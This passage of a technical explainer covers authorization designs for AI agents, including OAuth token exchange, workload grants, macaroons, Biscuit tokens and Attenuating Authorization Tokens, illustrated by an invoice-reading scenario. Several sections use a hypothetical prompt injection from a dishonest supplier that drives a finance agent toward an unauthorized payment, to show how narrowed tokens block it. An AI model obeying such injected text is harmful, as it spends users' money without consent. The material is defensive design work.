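Alice does not have to open a browser, unlike when the document store sent her a link. The storage company's server must refuse the request if it cannot identify her. Schwenkschuster and colleagues recommend addressing the grant to only one server, because otherwise the storage company could present it to a third company and gain access there.

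The two companies must set up this trust beforehand, which takes work for every pair. Many companies have already done something similar for single sign-on, where employees use one company account to log in to many outside services. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes a design, also known as Cross-App Access, that reuses that arrangement.

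In this version, Alice logs in to her assistant through her employer's identity provider, which handles single sign-on. The assistant sends proof of that login to the identity provider and receives a grant for the storage company's authorization server. The grant identifies Alice, the assistant and the server that should accept it. The storage company already relies on the same identity provider when Alice logs in directly, so it can recognise her. It still issues its own tokens and decides what to allow.

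This works for the program that Alice logs in to. A program further along, such as the document store, usually has an access token but no proof of her login, so it would need the general method.

MCP's enterprise-managed authorization applies the identity-assertion grant to MCP servers. An administrator decides centrally which employees may use which servers, and employees don't have to approve each connection. Anthropic released it for Claude's business customers on 24 August 2026, according to WorkOS's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA and your MCP server needs a new grant type* (2026). An MCP server's authorization server must accept the signed grants and record which identity provider it trusts for each customer.

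With this change, the employer gives consent instead of the employee. This seems right for company invoices, since they belong to the company and administrators are less likely than a hurried employee to approve a strange client called "Invoice Helper". But if an administrator approves too much, the mistake affects everyone at once, and Alice never sees an approval screen where she might notice it.

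### An agent that asks in its own name

Some agents don't act for a particular user like Alice. An agent might check for overdue invoices every night, or answer questions in a chat channel that the whole accounts department uses. Anthropic's *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026) argues that these agents tend to end up with a shared API key or service account. The services they call then can't tell one agent from another, and an administrator who wants to cut off one agent has to replace the key for all of them.

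The Workload Authorization Grant gives each agent its own identity. Carleton, Steele and colleagues (2026), in the IETF draft *Workload Authorization Grant*, describe a procedure in which an administrator registers the agent platform once with a service's authorization server. The platform can then create as many agents as it likes without telling the server about them. When an agent needs access, the platform signs a short-lived grant for it. For the nightly invoice check, the grant might contain:

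```
{
  "iss": "company-agent-platform",
  "sub": "agent-7f3d",
  "nickname": "Overdue invoice checker",
  "roles": ["accounts-team"],
  "aud": "document-store-authorization-server",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "iat": 1796118000,
  "exp": 1796118300,
  "jti": "a41c08"
}
```

The subject is now the agent itself. The authorization server verifies the platform's signature, looks up the permissions it grants to agents with the `accounts-team` role, and returns an access token, even if it has never seen this agent before. The platform must never reuse an agent's identifier for another agent. The nickname is only for display, because whoever sets it could choose one that imitates another agent or a person.

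The draft does not cover agents acting for a user, although Carleton and colleagues intend the grant to work with delegation methods in which the agent is the actor. Used alone, the grant can create the same confused-deputy problem as a service account if Bob asks the agent in the accounts channel for another region's invoices. The log will at least show which agent fetched them.

An administrator can reduce this risk by giving the agent less access than the team has. In an example from the draft, a database team's agents can read and comment on tickets but have fewer permissions than the team's members. Anthropic takes another approach in Claude Tag, which puts Claude into Slack channels. According to Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag*, low-risk tools run under the agent's identity in shared channels, while personal or team-specific tools stay in direct messages and run as the user.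 Administrators on Enterprise plans can also decide who may invoke Claude. This approach works as long as everyone who can ask the agent in a channel is allowed to see everything it can reach from there.

Every registered service has to trust the platform, because whoever controls the platform's signing identity can create agents that all of those services will accept. The grant is also a bearer credential, and the draft leaves open whether to require proof of possession and whether a server must reject a reused grant.

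Companies have started using the design anyway. *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it is in public beta in Claude Tag and in private beta in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosting agents. The monitoring company Datadog and the analytics company PostHog accept the grants at their MCP servers. The pharmacy and insurance company CVS Health uses them to connect agents to its internal servers.

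### Credentials that tie the user to the agent

The Workload Authorization Grant identifies the agent but not the user, while the identity-assertion grant identifies the user and the client program but provides little information about the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) extends OAuth and OpenID Connect with credentials that link the user to the agent.

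The design uses three tokens. The first is the ordinary ID token that a login system issues when Alice signs in. The second is an ID token for the agent, which describes what kind of system it is. The third is a delegation token, which refers to the other two and records that Alice has authorized this agent within a certain scope and for a certain time. A service can check all three and trace an action back to a person.

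An `act` field records who was acting when the authorization server issued a token. The delegation token records the grant of authority itself, so a service can check that Alice appointed this agent. South and colleagues also propose translating limits that a user writes in plain language into access rules that people can audit. A model could mistranslate "only look at November", but Alice or an administrator could read the resulting rule before the agent opened any invoices. Their paper does not measure how well users would write or check such limits.

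### How far the standards have got

Anyone can submit a proposal to the IETF as an individual draft. A working group may then adopt it, and the IETF's steering group approves it before publication. Anthropic calls the Workload Authorization Grant "an open standard", but its editors describe the draft as early and exploratory. They work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Okta, Defakto and Ping Identity, and say the draft does not represent their employers' plans.

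| Design | Whom the credential identifies | Where it works | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (Jones and colleagues) | user, and optionally the acting programs | wherever one authorization server can judge the tokens | Proposed Standard since January 2020 |
| Transaction tokens (Tulshibagwale and colleagues) | user or program, with details of the call | inside one trust domain | working group agreed on a draft from July 2026 and planned to submit it for approval in December |
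| Identity chaining (Schwenkschuster and colleagues) | user, and optionally earlier services | between trust domains | approved, and awaiting publication as of October 2026 |
| Identity-assertion grant (Parecki and colleagues) | user and client program | between services that share an identity provider | working-group draft, revised in October 2026 |
| Workload Authorization Grant (Carleton and colleagues) | agent | between an agent platform and outside services | individual draft, revised in November 2026 |

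Other proposals compete with these. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, notes that two independent designs for agent authorization are both called AAuth. The IETF's OAuth working group also held a series of online meetings in September 2026 on whether OAuth's basic assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement (Flanagan, 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*).

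### What the exchanges cost

Token exchange adds a request before the first call to each service and another whenever a token expires, while forwarding a token adds none. With one-minute tokens, a half-hour task that keeps using three services needs about 90 exchanges. Longer-lived tokens would reduce that number, but a thief could use a stolen one for longer.

The authorization server has to be available for every exchange. If it fails, agents with one-minute tokens will stop within about a minute, including those halfway through a task. A request that crosses into another company needs both companies' servers. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both are available about 99.8% of the time. The server is also an attractive target, because someone who controls it can issue tokens in anyone's name.

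The scopes remain coarse, because asking for the token again at each step doesn't limit `invoices.read` to November. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows a structured description instead, which Parecki and colleagues support in their grant. For Alice it might be:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "invoice",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "month": "2026-11"
}]
```

The document store and the authorization server must agree on what these fields mean, and the store must enforce them. This takes extra work for each kind of resource, whereas a company can define a scope such as `invoices.read` in a few minutes.

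Another weakness comes from sending two tokens in one request. The standard requires the server to validate the subject token and the actor token, but doesn't require evidence that they belong together. Suppose a reporting agent finds Alice's token in a log and sends it as the subject token, with its own as the actor token. Both are genuine, so a server that checks only that each token is valid will issue a new one showing that the reporting agent acts for Alice, although she never asked it to do anything. The authorization server is then a confused deputy, because it has used its power to issue a token for a program that had no right to one.

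A `may_act` field would stop this, and so would a rule that only the audience of a token may exchange it. Neither helps if the finance agent is working for Alice and Bob at once and attaches Alice's token to Bob's job by mistake. The finance agent is authorized to act for both of them, so the server has no grounds to refuse the exchange. South and colleagues' delegation token would not reveal the mistake either, unless it identified the particular job.

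The `act` entries record the chain of programs, which would help an investigator afterwards, but they don't limit what each program can do. Five programs could each exchange a token, and if each exchange added an accurate `act` entry but left the scope unchanged, the last program would have as much authority as the first. In the attack by the dishonest supplier, the payment token could correctly show the finance agent acting for Alice after the assistant, and the payment service would still pay.

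Even as a record, the chain depends on the servers that write it. The programs listed in the `act` field do not sign their own entries, and a server that issues a grant for another domain may add, remove or change fields. It may have good reasons, such as hiding internal details from an outside company. In an individual draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) writes that existing specifications define no consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token. Two companies may therefore record the same chain differently.

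### What a company gains

The dependence on one server has advantages too. The authorization server checks every exchange, so a company can set its rules in one place. If the company decides that the finance agent may no longer make payments for trainees, it can change one policy without changing the code of the document store or payment service. The server's log also records which agents requested access to which services, including requests that the server refused.

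To cut off the finance agent, an administrator only has to disable it at the authorization server, which then refuses its next exchange. With one-minute tokens, the agent loses its remaining access within a minute, even if no service checks whether a token has been cancelled. With longer-lived tokens, the agent can keep its access for longer, because cancelling Alice's original token does not automatically cancel the tokens issued from it.

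Token exchange also works with existing software. The document store receives an ordinary access token and can validate it as it always has, though it needs some changes to use the `act` field. Vendors are still adding the feature. FusionAuth, which sells login software, introduced token exchange in version 1.70 for AI agents that act on behalf of users.

For a company whose services all trust one authorization server, token exchange seems a better default than forwarding Alice's token or giving the finance agent a broad service account. It is less suitable when agents divide work in ways nobody planned. If the finance agent needs a helper to read a single invoice, it cannot narrow its own signed token. It has to ask the authorization server for a narrower one, and the server must be reachable, recognise the helper, and be able to express access to one invoice.

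## Capability tokens that their holder can narrow

Several token formats let any holder add restrictions to a token but let nobody remove them. With such a token, the finance agent could give a helper access to a single invoice without calling the authorization server. These formats adapt capabilities, which began inside operating systems, for programs connected only by a network.

### From protected memory to a string

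A capability-based operating system keeps capabilities in protected memory, so a program can use the ones it has but cannot make one up. A network service has no such control over its callers. It receives a string of characters, which anyone could type, so the string must either be too long to guess or contain proof that someone with the right to grant access created it.

The simplest example of a capability token is the unlisted web link that photo and document sites offer. The link contains a long random value and opens one file for anyone who has it, so it both names the file and grants access. But the holder can't narrow that access. To give someone access for only an hour, the holder has to ask the site for a different link.

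*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a credential that any holder can narrow by adding conditions, called caveats. A macaroon grants access to the service that created it only if all its caveats are met.

### The chain of hashes

The construction uses HMAC, a keyed hash that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short value. Nobody can compute the value without the key or recover the key from the value. Birgisson and colleagues call the result a signature, although it involves no public key.

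Suppose the document store gives Alice's assistant a macaroon for her files. The store chooses a secret root key *K* and an identifier that lets it look up *K* and Alice's account later. It hashes the identifier under *K* to get the first signature, *s0*, and sends the assistant the identifier and *s0*.

The finance agent only needs to read November's invoices, and only until 10:00. The assistant adds three caveats and hashes each one under the previous signature:

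```
s0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "operation = read")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "folder = /invoices/2026-11/")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 2026-12-01T10:00:00Z")
```

The store computed the first line. The assistant computes the other three without contacting the store, then sends the finance agent this macaroon:

```
identifier: a91f
caveats:    operation = read
            folder = /invoices/2026-11/
            time < 2026-12-01T10:00:00Z
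signature:  s3
```

The macaroon contains only the last signature. The assistant keeps *s0*, so its own access does not change. To let a helper read one invoice, the finance agent adds `file = 0417.pdf`, hashes that under *s3*, and sends the helper the result.

### Checking a macaroon

The store starts from the root key and repeats the calculation:

```
verify(macaroon, request):
    sig = HMAC(root_key(macaroon.identifier), macaroon.identifier)
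    for caveat in macaroon.caveats:
        if caveat is not true of request: refuse
        sig = HMAC(sig, caveat)
    if sig differs from macaroon.signature: refuse
    allow
```

If the finance agent asks at 09:45 to read `/invoices/2026-11/0417.pdf`, every caveat is true and the calculation ends in *s3*, so the store returns the invoice. The store would refuse a request to delete that file, a request for an October invoice, or any request after 10:00.

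The finance agent cannot remove the expiry time, because a macaroon with only the other two caveats needs the signature *s2*. The agent cannot recover *s2* from *s3*, because the assistant used *s2* as the key when it computed *s3*, and HMAC does not reveal its key. Changing the expiry to 11:00 also requires *s2*. Removing the first caveat, `operation = read`, requires *s0*, because every later signature depends on that caveat and would have to be recomputed.

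Adding a caveat can't widen access either, because every caveat must be true. If the finance agent adds `operation = write`, each request must be both a read and a write, so the macaroon no longer works for anything. All of this depends on the assistant keeping the earlier signatures secret. Anyone who obtains *s0* can start again without any of the three caveats.

### Conditions that another service confirms

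The store can check the operation, folder and time itself, but not whether Alice is still logged in at her company. For conditions like this, a macaroon can include a third-party caveat, which requires proof from another service. Birgisson and colleagues consider third-party caveats their main innovation.

Suppose the assistant wants the company's login service to confirm that Alice is logged in:

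1. The assistant creates a random key, *r*. It encrypts *r* and the condition `user = alice` so that only the login service can read them. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, an engineering post described below, calls this the ticket.
2. The assistant also encrypts *r* under the macaroon's current signature, *s3*. The store can read this second copy, called the challenge, because it can recompute *s3*.
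3. The assistant adds the challenge and the ticket to the macaroon as a fourth caveat and hashes them under *s3* to get *s4*. It gives the macaroon to the finance agent with *s4* as the signature.
4. The finance agent sends the ticket to the login service, which decrypts it and checks that Alice is logged in.
5. The login service returns a small macaroon, called a discharge, with the ticket as its identifier and *r* as its root key. It can add its own caveats, such as an expiry time one minute away.
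6. The finance agent sends both macaroons to the store. The store decrypts *r* from the challenge and uses it to check the discharge.

The finance agent cannot forge the discharge because it never obtains *r*. Only the login service can read the ticket, and reading the challenge requires *s3*, which the assistant kept.

Before step 6, the finance agent also hashes the discharge's signature together with the main macaroon's, which ties the discharge to that macaroon. Otherwise, if the finance agent mistakenly sent both macaroons to a malicious service, that service could reuse the discharge to satisfy the same caveat in another macaroon.

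The store and the login service never communicate, and the store does not learn that the condition concerns Alice. The hosting company Fly.io uses this separation in its access tokens. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly* (2024) explains that a customer's main macaroon lists permissions but works only with a discharge from Fly.io's login service, so customers can almost safely email it to each other. Fly.io also built a bot that issues discharges through the chat service Slack, although its hosting platform has no connection to Slack.

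### Whoever can check a macaroon can create one

A service needs the root key to check a macaroon, and anyone with the root key can create a macaroon with no restrictions. This is harmless if one service both issues and checks the macaroons. But if ten services have to accept the same macaroon, all ten need the key, and an attacker who breaks into any one of them can create macaroons that the others will accept.

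"If you can verify a Macaroon, you can generate one," Fly.io wrote in a post. This was a problem for the company because it had thousands of servers. So an isolated service holds the root keys and checks signatures, while any server can check whether a request satisfies the caveats.

This makes verification, but not narrowing, depend on a central service again. According to Fly.io's *Operationalizing Macaroons* (2025), caches handle more than 98% of checks. Once a server knows that a macaroon is valid, it can check any narrower one derived from it, because the known signature is the key used to sign the next caveat. The central service has about 5,000 lines of code and a database of a few dozen megabytes. Fly.io still dislikes depending on it, because when a check misses the cache, the request may have to cross an ocean.

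### Biscuit's public-key signatures

Another hosting company, Clever Cloud, wanted tokens that any of its services could check without being able to create them. A customer's request passes through many services, and some, such as the one that launches virtual machines, have no information about which customer made it. With ordinary signed tokens, each service would have received all the rights attached to the request. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) announced a format that combines the narrowing of macaroons with public-key signatures, which are created with a private key and checked with a public key that cannot create them.

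A Biscuit token is a series of blocks. The specification for Biscuit chains them together as follows:

1. The document store generates a new key pair. It writes the first block, which grants rights, and signs the block and the new public key with its root private key. It puts the new private key in the token.
2. To narrow the token, the assistant generates another key pair and writes a block of restrictions. It signs that block and its new public key with the private key it found in the token.
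3. The assistant replaces the old private key in the token with its own new one, then deletes the old one. The finance agent can now add a block in the same way.

Leaving out some labels, the first two signatures are:

```
sig_0 = sign(root_private_key, block_0 + public_key_1)
sig_1 = sign(private_key_1,    block_1 + public_key_2)
```

A service needs only the store's root public key to check the whole chain, because each block supplies the key for checking the next one. The service then confirms that the private key in the token matches the last public key. The finance agent can't remove the assistant's block, because the shortened token would have to end with `private_key_1`, which the assistant deleted. A holder can also seal a token by replacing the private key with a final signature, so that nobody can add another block.

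Blocks contain statements in a version of Datalog, a small logic language. The store's first block for Alice might be:

```
right("/invoices/", "read");
right("/invoices/", "write");
```

The assistant then adds its restrictions as checks:

```
check if operation("read");
check if resource($file), $file.starts_with("/invoices/2026-11/");
check if time($now), $now < 2026-12-01T10:00:00Z;
```

When a request arrives, the service adds facts about it, such as the file, the operation and the time. Every check must succeed, and one of the service's own policies must then allow the request. If no policy matches, the service refuses it.

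If the holder of a Biscuit token adds a block containing `right("/payroll/", "read")`, the service's policies ignore that right by default, because they use only facts from the first block and from the service itself. If a service needs confirmation from someone else, it can trust blocks signed with a particular outside key, which serve much the same purpose as third-party caveats.

A macaroon works only at a service that has its root key, usually the one that issued it. Biscuit tokens, which can be verified publicly, lack this restriction. If a company uses one root key for Biscuit tokens at both the document store and the payment service, both can validate the same token, so its rights have to specify the service as well as the file, much as an OAuth token needs an audience.

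### SPKI and its descendants

Delegation with public keys is older than either format. In 1999 the IETF published RFC 2693, an experimental specification for the Simple Public Key Infrastructure (SPKI), which incorporated ideas from SDSI, a related design. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) identifies SPKI as the ancestor of today's narrowable tokens.

An SPKI certificate grants authority from one key to another and specifies whether the recipient may pass it on. Alice's request might use these two certificates:

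| From | To | May delegate | Authority | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document store's key | Assistant's key | yes | read and write `/invoices/` | 31 December |
| Assistant's key | Finance agent's key | no | read `/invoices/2026-11/` | 10:00 on 1 December |

The store combines the certificates by keeping only the authority and period they share, so the finance agent can read the November folder until 10:00 but cannot delegate that right. If the assistant had written "read `/payroll/`" in its certificate, the certificates would have no authority in common.

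SPKI certificates also require proof of possession. Birgisson and colleagues admit that macaroons' only real advantages over such systems are efficiency and ease of adoption. They attribute SPKI's limited use in cloud services to slow cryptography, the need for infrastructure to revoke certificates, and long-lived public keys that let services link a person's activities.

Two newer formats follow the same pattern. User Controlled Authorization Networks (UCAN) lets a user's key be the source of authority, so an application can delegate access without a central server. Each delegation is a signed token issued to another key, and the recipient presents it with the earlier tokens to show where the authority came from. Authorization Capabilities for Linked Data, a draft from a World Wide Web Consortium community group, expresses a similar chain as structured documents. Each capability includes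 the web address of the resource it covers and the key that may use the capability.

### When such a token is a capability

An authorization server could issue an ordinary access token that, like the assistant's macaroon, only allows the finance agent to read the November folder until 10:00. But the holder of that token would have to return to the server to get a narrower one, whereas the holder of a macaroon can narrow it without contacting the server.

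Being able to narrow a token does not make it a capability in Hardy's sense. For that, it must pass two tests:

- The token must name the resource as well as permit the action.
- The service must not allow anything that the token alone would not permit.

A macaroon whose only caveat is `operation = read` fails the naming test. Suppose the finance agent holds one from Alice and one from Bob, and Bob asks for an invoice from a region he may not see. If the agent attaches Alice's macaroon by mistake, the store returns the invoice. If Bob instead has to supply a macaroon that names the invoice, and the agent uses that macaroon for his request, the agent has no separate invoice name to pair with the wrong permission, and Bob cannot supply a valid macaroon for an invoice he may not see.

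The November macaroon names a folder, but the request still specifies which file to open within it. The macaroon therefore works as a capability for the folder but not for any particular invoice. If some of November's invoices are more sensitive than others, the assistant should add the file names too.

The store would fail the other test if it recognised the finance agent's service account and allowed any request that either the account or the macaroon permitted. The finance agent could then read October's invoices despite the folder caveat. Tymshare's operating system had the same flaw, because it accepted either the compiler's licence or the customer's permission.

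Birgisson and colleagues call macaroons credentials rather than capabilities because holding one is necessary for access but not always sufficient. The service might also require a discharge or check that the person who granted access still owns the file. This distinction matters less for the confused-deputy problem, where the danger is extra authority that turns a refusal into an approval. These checks can only cause a refusal, so they give a deputy no additional authority to misuse.

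A macaroon does not limit the other credentials an agent holds. The payment service does not accept the document store's macaroon, so if that is the finance agent's only credential, the dishonest supplier's injected instruction cannot produce a payment. If the agent also has a service account for payments, the macaroon does not prevent one. In Niyikiza's *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (2026), the agent therefore acts under the token it received and not under standing authority of its own.

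### Stolen tokens

Macaroons and Biscuit tokens are bearer tokens by default. Someone who steals the finance agent's macaroon can read November's invoices until 10:00 but cannot remove the caveats that set those limits. A stolen token with `invoices.read` would expose more.

Narrowing a token takes so little work that the finance agent can do it before each request, adding caveats that restrict the token to that one file and make it expire within seconds. This limits the damage further, because a token copied from a log is probably useless. Birgisson and colleagues tested this with a web-based photo editor that received access to one image for a few seconds. They point out that an editor using OAuth in the usual way might get access to all of a user's photos for an hour or more.

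The holder can also add a caveat that requires requests to come from a particular network address or to be signed with a particular key. Requiring a signature adds proof of possession. Fly.io restricts some of its internal macaroons to a single virtual machine.

None of this protects the broader token that the assistant kept. Asor notes that deriving a narrower token leaves its parent valid, so a thief who breaks into the assistant gets the parent's full authority. (Cancelling a token and everything derived from it is a separate problem.)

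### Restrictions that the service does not understand

A caveat in the original macaroon design is an uninterpreted string. If the store doesn't recognise `folder = /invoices/2026-11/`, it must refuse the request, since ignoring the caveat would give the finance agent access that the assistant meant to withhold. Birgisson and colleagues' verification procedure refuses such requests automatically, because it accepts only caveats that the service has confirmed to be true. Biscuit software must likewise reject blocks written in a newer version of the format than it supports.

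Refusal is safe but inconvenient, because legitimate requests will fail if the assistant's developers start using a new kind of caveat before the store's developers add support for it.

A caveat that the service misinterprets is more dangerous. If the assistant writes `folder = /invoices/2026-1` and the store allows any path that starts with those characters, the finance agent can read October's and December's invoices as well as November's. Fly.io rejected the open-source macaroon library partly because the library treats caveats as untyped data, and defined its own caveat types. Biscuit reduces this problem by giving all services the same logic language, but each service must then run a Datalog engine, and a fact such as `resource` must still mean the same thing in every service.

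Another problem is that a macaroon allows whatever its caveats don't exclude. Birgisson and colleagues describe a storage service that adds a "delete" operation after issuing macaroons. An old macaroon with a folder caveat but no operation caveat would seem to permit deletion. The service should refuse the new operation unless a macaroon explicitly allows it.

Some tasks are awkward to express in a single macaroon because all its caveats must be true. If the finance agent needs to read November's invoices and write one summary file, the caveat `operation = read` would block the write. The assistant can give it two macaroons, one for reading the folder and one for writing the file, which also ties each permission to the resource it applies to.

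### Size and speed

Adding a caveat to a macaroon replaces the signature instead of adding another, so the token grows only by the caveat and a little formatting. The three caveats in Alice's example total 70 bytes of text. A third-party caveat takes more space because it adds two encrypted values and requires a discharge.

Biscuit tokens grow faster because each block has its own signature and public key. In an example from the documentation for Biscuit's programming library, a token that grants four rights takes 249 bytes, and adding a block with one check brings it to 385. A text-encoded token with about twenty of these 136-byte blocks would fit in a 4,096-byte browser cookie. That is enough for most delegation chains, but an agent that adds a block before every call in a long task should add it to the original token each time.

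The published timings come from different machines and programming languages, so they show only rough differences. The macaroon figures come from a prototype that Birgisson and colleagues ran in Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. The Biscuit figures come from CodSpeed's benchmark report *6.0.0 beta2*, which covers a pre-release version of the library run on a simulated processor.

| Operation | Time in milliseconds |
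|---|---|
| Create a macaroon | 0.02 |
| Add a caveat | 0.06 |
| Verify a macaroon | 0.07 |
| Create a Biscuit token with one block | 0.25 |
| Verify a Biscuit token with five blocks | 1.2 |

Most of the time taken to verify a Biscuit token goes to checking its signatures (about 1 of 1.2 milliseconds in CodSpeed's *6.0.0 alpha2*), so evaluating its logic rules adds little time.

Birgisson and colleagues considered a public-key version of macaroons in 2014 but thought it might be too slow. Each delegation would need a new key pair, and their server could generate only 18 a second with RSA, the signature method they tested. With newer signature methods, Biscuit can create an entire token, including a key pair, in about a quarter of a millisecond, which removes that obstacle. Even the slower of the two formats adds almost nothing to the time an AI agent's model takes to generate its next call.

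### Who uses them

Fly.io wrote in a 2024 post that practically nobody uses macaroons, and a year later the company described itself as their largest user on the internet. Madden's slides (2024) are favourable to macaroons overall but list some reasons to avoid them: they have no formal standard, few people like the library that developers treat as one, and a team that adopts them takes on an unfamiliar technology.

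Some companies add macaroons to OAuth instead of replacing it. Ping Identity's *Macaroons* documents an authorization server that can issue them in place of ordinary access tokens. A client gets one token with a broad scope and derives narrower ones for the services it calls. Madden describes using standard OAuth fields, including scope, audience and expiry time, as caveats. When a service asks the authorization server about a token, the server's answer takes the caveats into account, so the service does not need the root key. But the service must contact the server, so it loses some of the independence that macaroons offer.

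Biscuit has a public specification and libraries in several languages. Clever Cloud uses it to control access to the messaging system Apache Pulsar, giving each instance of its remote administration program a token that works for only one message channel. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, accepted Biscuit as a project in 2025, and version 6.0.0 followed that June.

Fly.io's experience also suggests that software will do most of the narrowing. Its customers can edit their own tokens but rarely do, while the company's internal software narrows tokens all the time. Alice is unlikely to write caveats for November's invoices herself, so her assistant's software would have to work them out from her request.

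## Capability tokens designed for chains of AI agents

Macaroons and Biscuit tokens can restrict almost anything, so each service has to define what a restriction means. Several proposals from 2026 are designed around the calls AI agents make to named tools with particular arguments. The most detailed is the Attenuating Authorization Token (AAT), which Niyikiza set out in an IETF draft dated 15 June 2026. Niyikiza works at Tenuo, the company behind the reference implementation. When announcing the draft to the IETF's OAuth working group, Niyikiza described the problem as agents receiving authority for a whole session and carrying it unchanged into every tool call and sub-agent.

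### Root, derived and leaf tokens

An AAT lists the tools its holder may call and the values each tool's arguments may take. It also contains the holder's public key. The authorization server signs the first token in a chain, called the root token. Without contacting the server, the root token's holder can use its own private key to sign a narrower token for another agent, called a derived token. That agent can then derive another. The holder of the last token in the chain, called the leaf token, calls the tool.

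For Alice's invoices, a chain might look like this:

| Token | Signer | Holder | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | authorization server | assistant | read invoices, pay suppliers |
| Derived | assistant | finance agent | read November's invoices |
| Leaf | finance agent | helper | read invoice 0417 |

The helper presents all three tokens to the document store. The store needs only the authorization server's public key in advance, because each token contains the key for checking the next one. All three tokens have the same format, and a token's role depends on its position in the chain. If the assistant called the store directly, its root token would also be the leaf.

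None of these tokens identifies Alice. Niyikiza left out the subject field because an agent deriving a token could write any name there. Without that field, the store can't look up what Alice may see, which it can do with an exchanged token. The authorization server therefore has to turn her permissions into tool restrictions when it issues the root token. For Bob, it would have to limit reading to his own region's invoices. If he changed jobs, the token would still allow reading the old region's invoices until it expired.

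### The six invariants

An enforcement point must reject a chain unless every derived token in it meets six conditions, which Niyikiza calls invariants:

| Invariant | Condition | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation authority | The parent token's holder signed the child | An outsider could add a token to someone else's chain |
| Depth | The child is exactly one step below its parent, and within a maximum that holders can lower but not raise | Chains could grow without limit |
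| Lifetime | The child expires no later than its parent | An agent could keep access after the original grant ended |
| Capability | The child has no tool that its parent lacks, and its constraints on arguments are at least as tight | An agent could give a helper more authority than it has |
| Link to the parent | The child contains a hash of its parent's signed contents | An agent could present a child with the wrong parent |
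| Proof of possession | The caller signs each tool call with the leaf holder's private key | Anyone who copied the chain could use it |

The capability invariant is C(child) ⊆ C(parent), where C(T) is the set of combinations of tool and arguments that token T permits.

The child token needs a hash of its parent because one holder can have several tokens for the same key, and the holder's signature on the child doesn't show which of them it came from. Suppose the finance agent has one token for Alice's summary and another for an audit, and both permit reading invoice 0417. It derives a token for a helper from Alice's. Without the hash, the helper could present its token with the audit token as the parent, and every signature would still be valid. The store would then record the access as part of the audit, and might allow it even if someone had cancelled Alice's job.

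The capability invariant also requires a derived token to constrain exactly the same arguments as its parent. This is because, if a token constrains any argument of a tool, the enforcement point must refuse calls that leave out a constrained argument or include one the token doesn't mention. If the root token constrains only `path`, the finance agent cannot add a constraint on `pages`, because every call that met it would include an argument the root token forbids. The authorization server can avoid this by listing `pages` with a wildcard, which allows any value until a later holder tightens it, but it has to know in advance which arguments later holders might want to restrict.

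### One file for half the time

Niyikiza gives an example with two files and a search tool. In shortened form, the tokens are:

```
root token, valid for 60 minutes
  read_file      path: one of /data/q3-report.pdf, /data/q4-report.pdf
  search_index   any arguments

derived token, issued 2 minutes later, valid for 30 minutes
  read_file      path: exactly /data/q3-report.pdf
```

The derived token allows only one of the two files, drops the search tool and expires 28 minutes before the root token. To read the report, its holder signs a proof for that one call, with these contents:

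```
token        <identifier of the derived token>
tool         read_file
arguments    path = /data/q3-report.pdf
service      tools.example.com
signed at    5 minutes after the root token was issued
identifier   <new for every proof>
```

The proof includes the tool and its arguments, so nobody can reuse it for a different call. A DPoP proof for an MCP server includes neither the tool nor its arguments.

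Now suppose the root token's holder tries to give another agent a payment tool as well:

```
"tools": {
  "read_file": {
    "path": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "/data/q3-report.pdf" }
  },
  "create_payment": {}
}
```

The empty braces would permit payments of any amount to anyone. Nothing prevents the holder from writing and signing this token. The agent that receives it presents the chain, and the enforcement point checks it in this order:

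1. The root token has a valid signature from the authorization server and has not expired.
2. The child's signature matches the holder's key in the root token.
3. The child is at depth 1, and the root token allows a depth of up to 3.
4. The child expires before the root token.
5. The child lists `create_payment`, which the root token doesn't. The enforcement point rejects the chain.

The enforcement point stops there, before it checks the hash, the proof or the call itself. The agent therefore can't use this token even to read the third-quarter report. Deriving another token without the payment tool would not help, because the enforcement point checks every pair of neighbouring tokens and the faulty pair would still be in the chain.

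If a supplier's text contains an injected instruction, the finance agent's model may produce a payment call while the agent holds a valid leaf token for reading invoices. The token chain passes verification, but the enforcement point refuses the call because the leaf token doesn't include a payment tool. This works only if the assistant left payments out of the token before the finance agent read the supplier's text.

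### Deciding whether one constraint is narrower than another

A service that checks a macaroon tests each caveat against the request and never has to compare one caveat with another. An AAT works differently because each token restates what its holder may do. The enforcement point has to establish that the child's version is no broader than the parent's, for calls that nobody has made yet. For a single argument, it needs to know whether this holds for every possible value *v*:

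if the child allows *v*, then the parent allows *v*.

It is easy to check whether one constraint falls within another when both are lists or ranges. A list of one file is within a list of that file and another, and a limit of 50 is within a limit of 100. But if a constraint could be any computer program, no procedure could answer the question for every pair, and an enforcement point that tried might run forever or have to stop and guess.

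AATs therefore have only nine built-in types of constraint, such as an exact value, a range and a list of allowed values. Anyone may register another type, but it must come with a comparison procedure that has three properties:

- It always finishes.
- It never accepts a child that is broader than its parent, although it may reject one that is actually narrower.
- Two independent implementations always give the same answer. Otherwise one service might accept a token that another rejects.

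Niyikiza's example of a new type is a constraint that limits `path` to a folder. The comparison must first resolve each `..`, which moves up one folder, because a child token's path could be `/data/../payroll`, which starts with `/data/` but refers to the payroll folder.

The rules sometimes require the enforcement point to reject a harmless token. Suppose a parent token permits payments of up to 100, and its holder derives a token that lets a helper pay either 10 or 20. Both amounts are within the limit, but the rules don't allow a range to be narrowed to a list of values, so the enforcement point must reject the derived token. The holder can instead derive two tokens, one for exactly 10 and one for exactly 20.

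The protection against broader tokens depends entirely on these comparison rules, which Niyikiza calls the novel part of the design. Automated checks with up to eight constraints and eight values have found no counterexample. These results are useful evidence, but they don't prove that the rules hold for larger cases, and formal verification is still in progress.

### What the tokens do not stop

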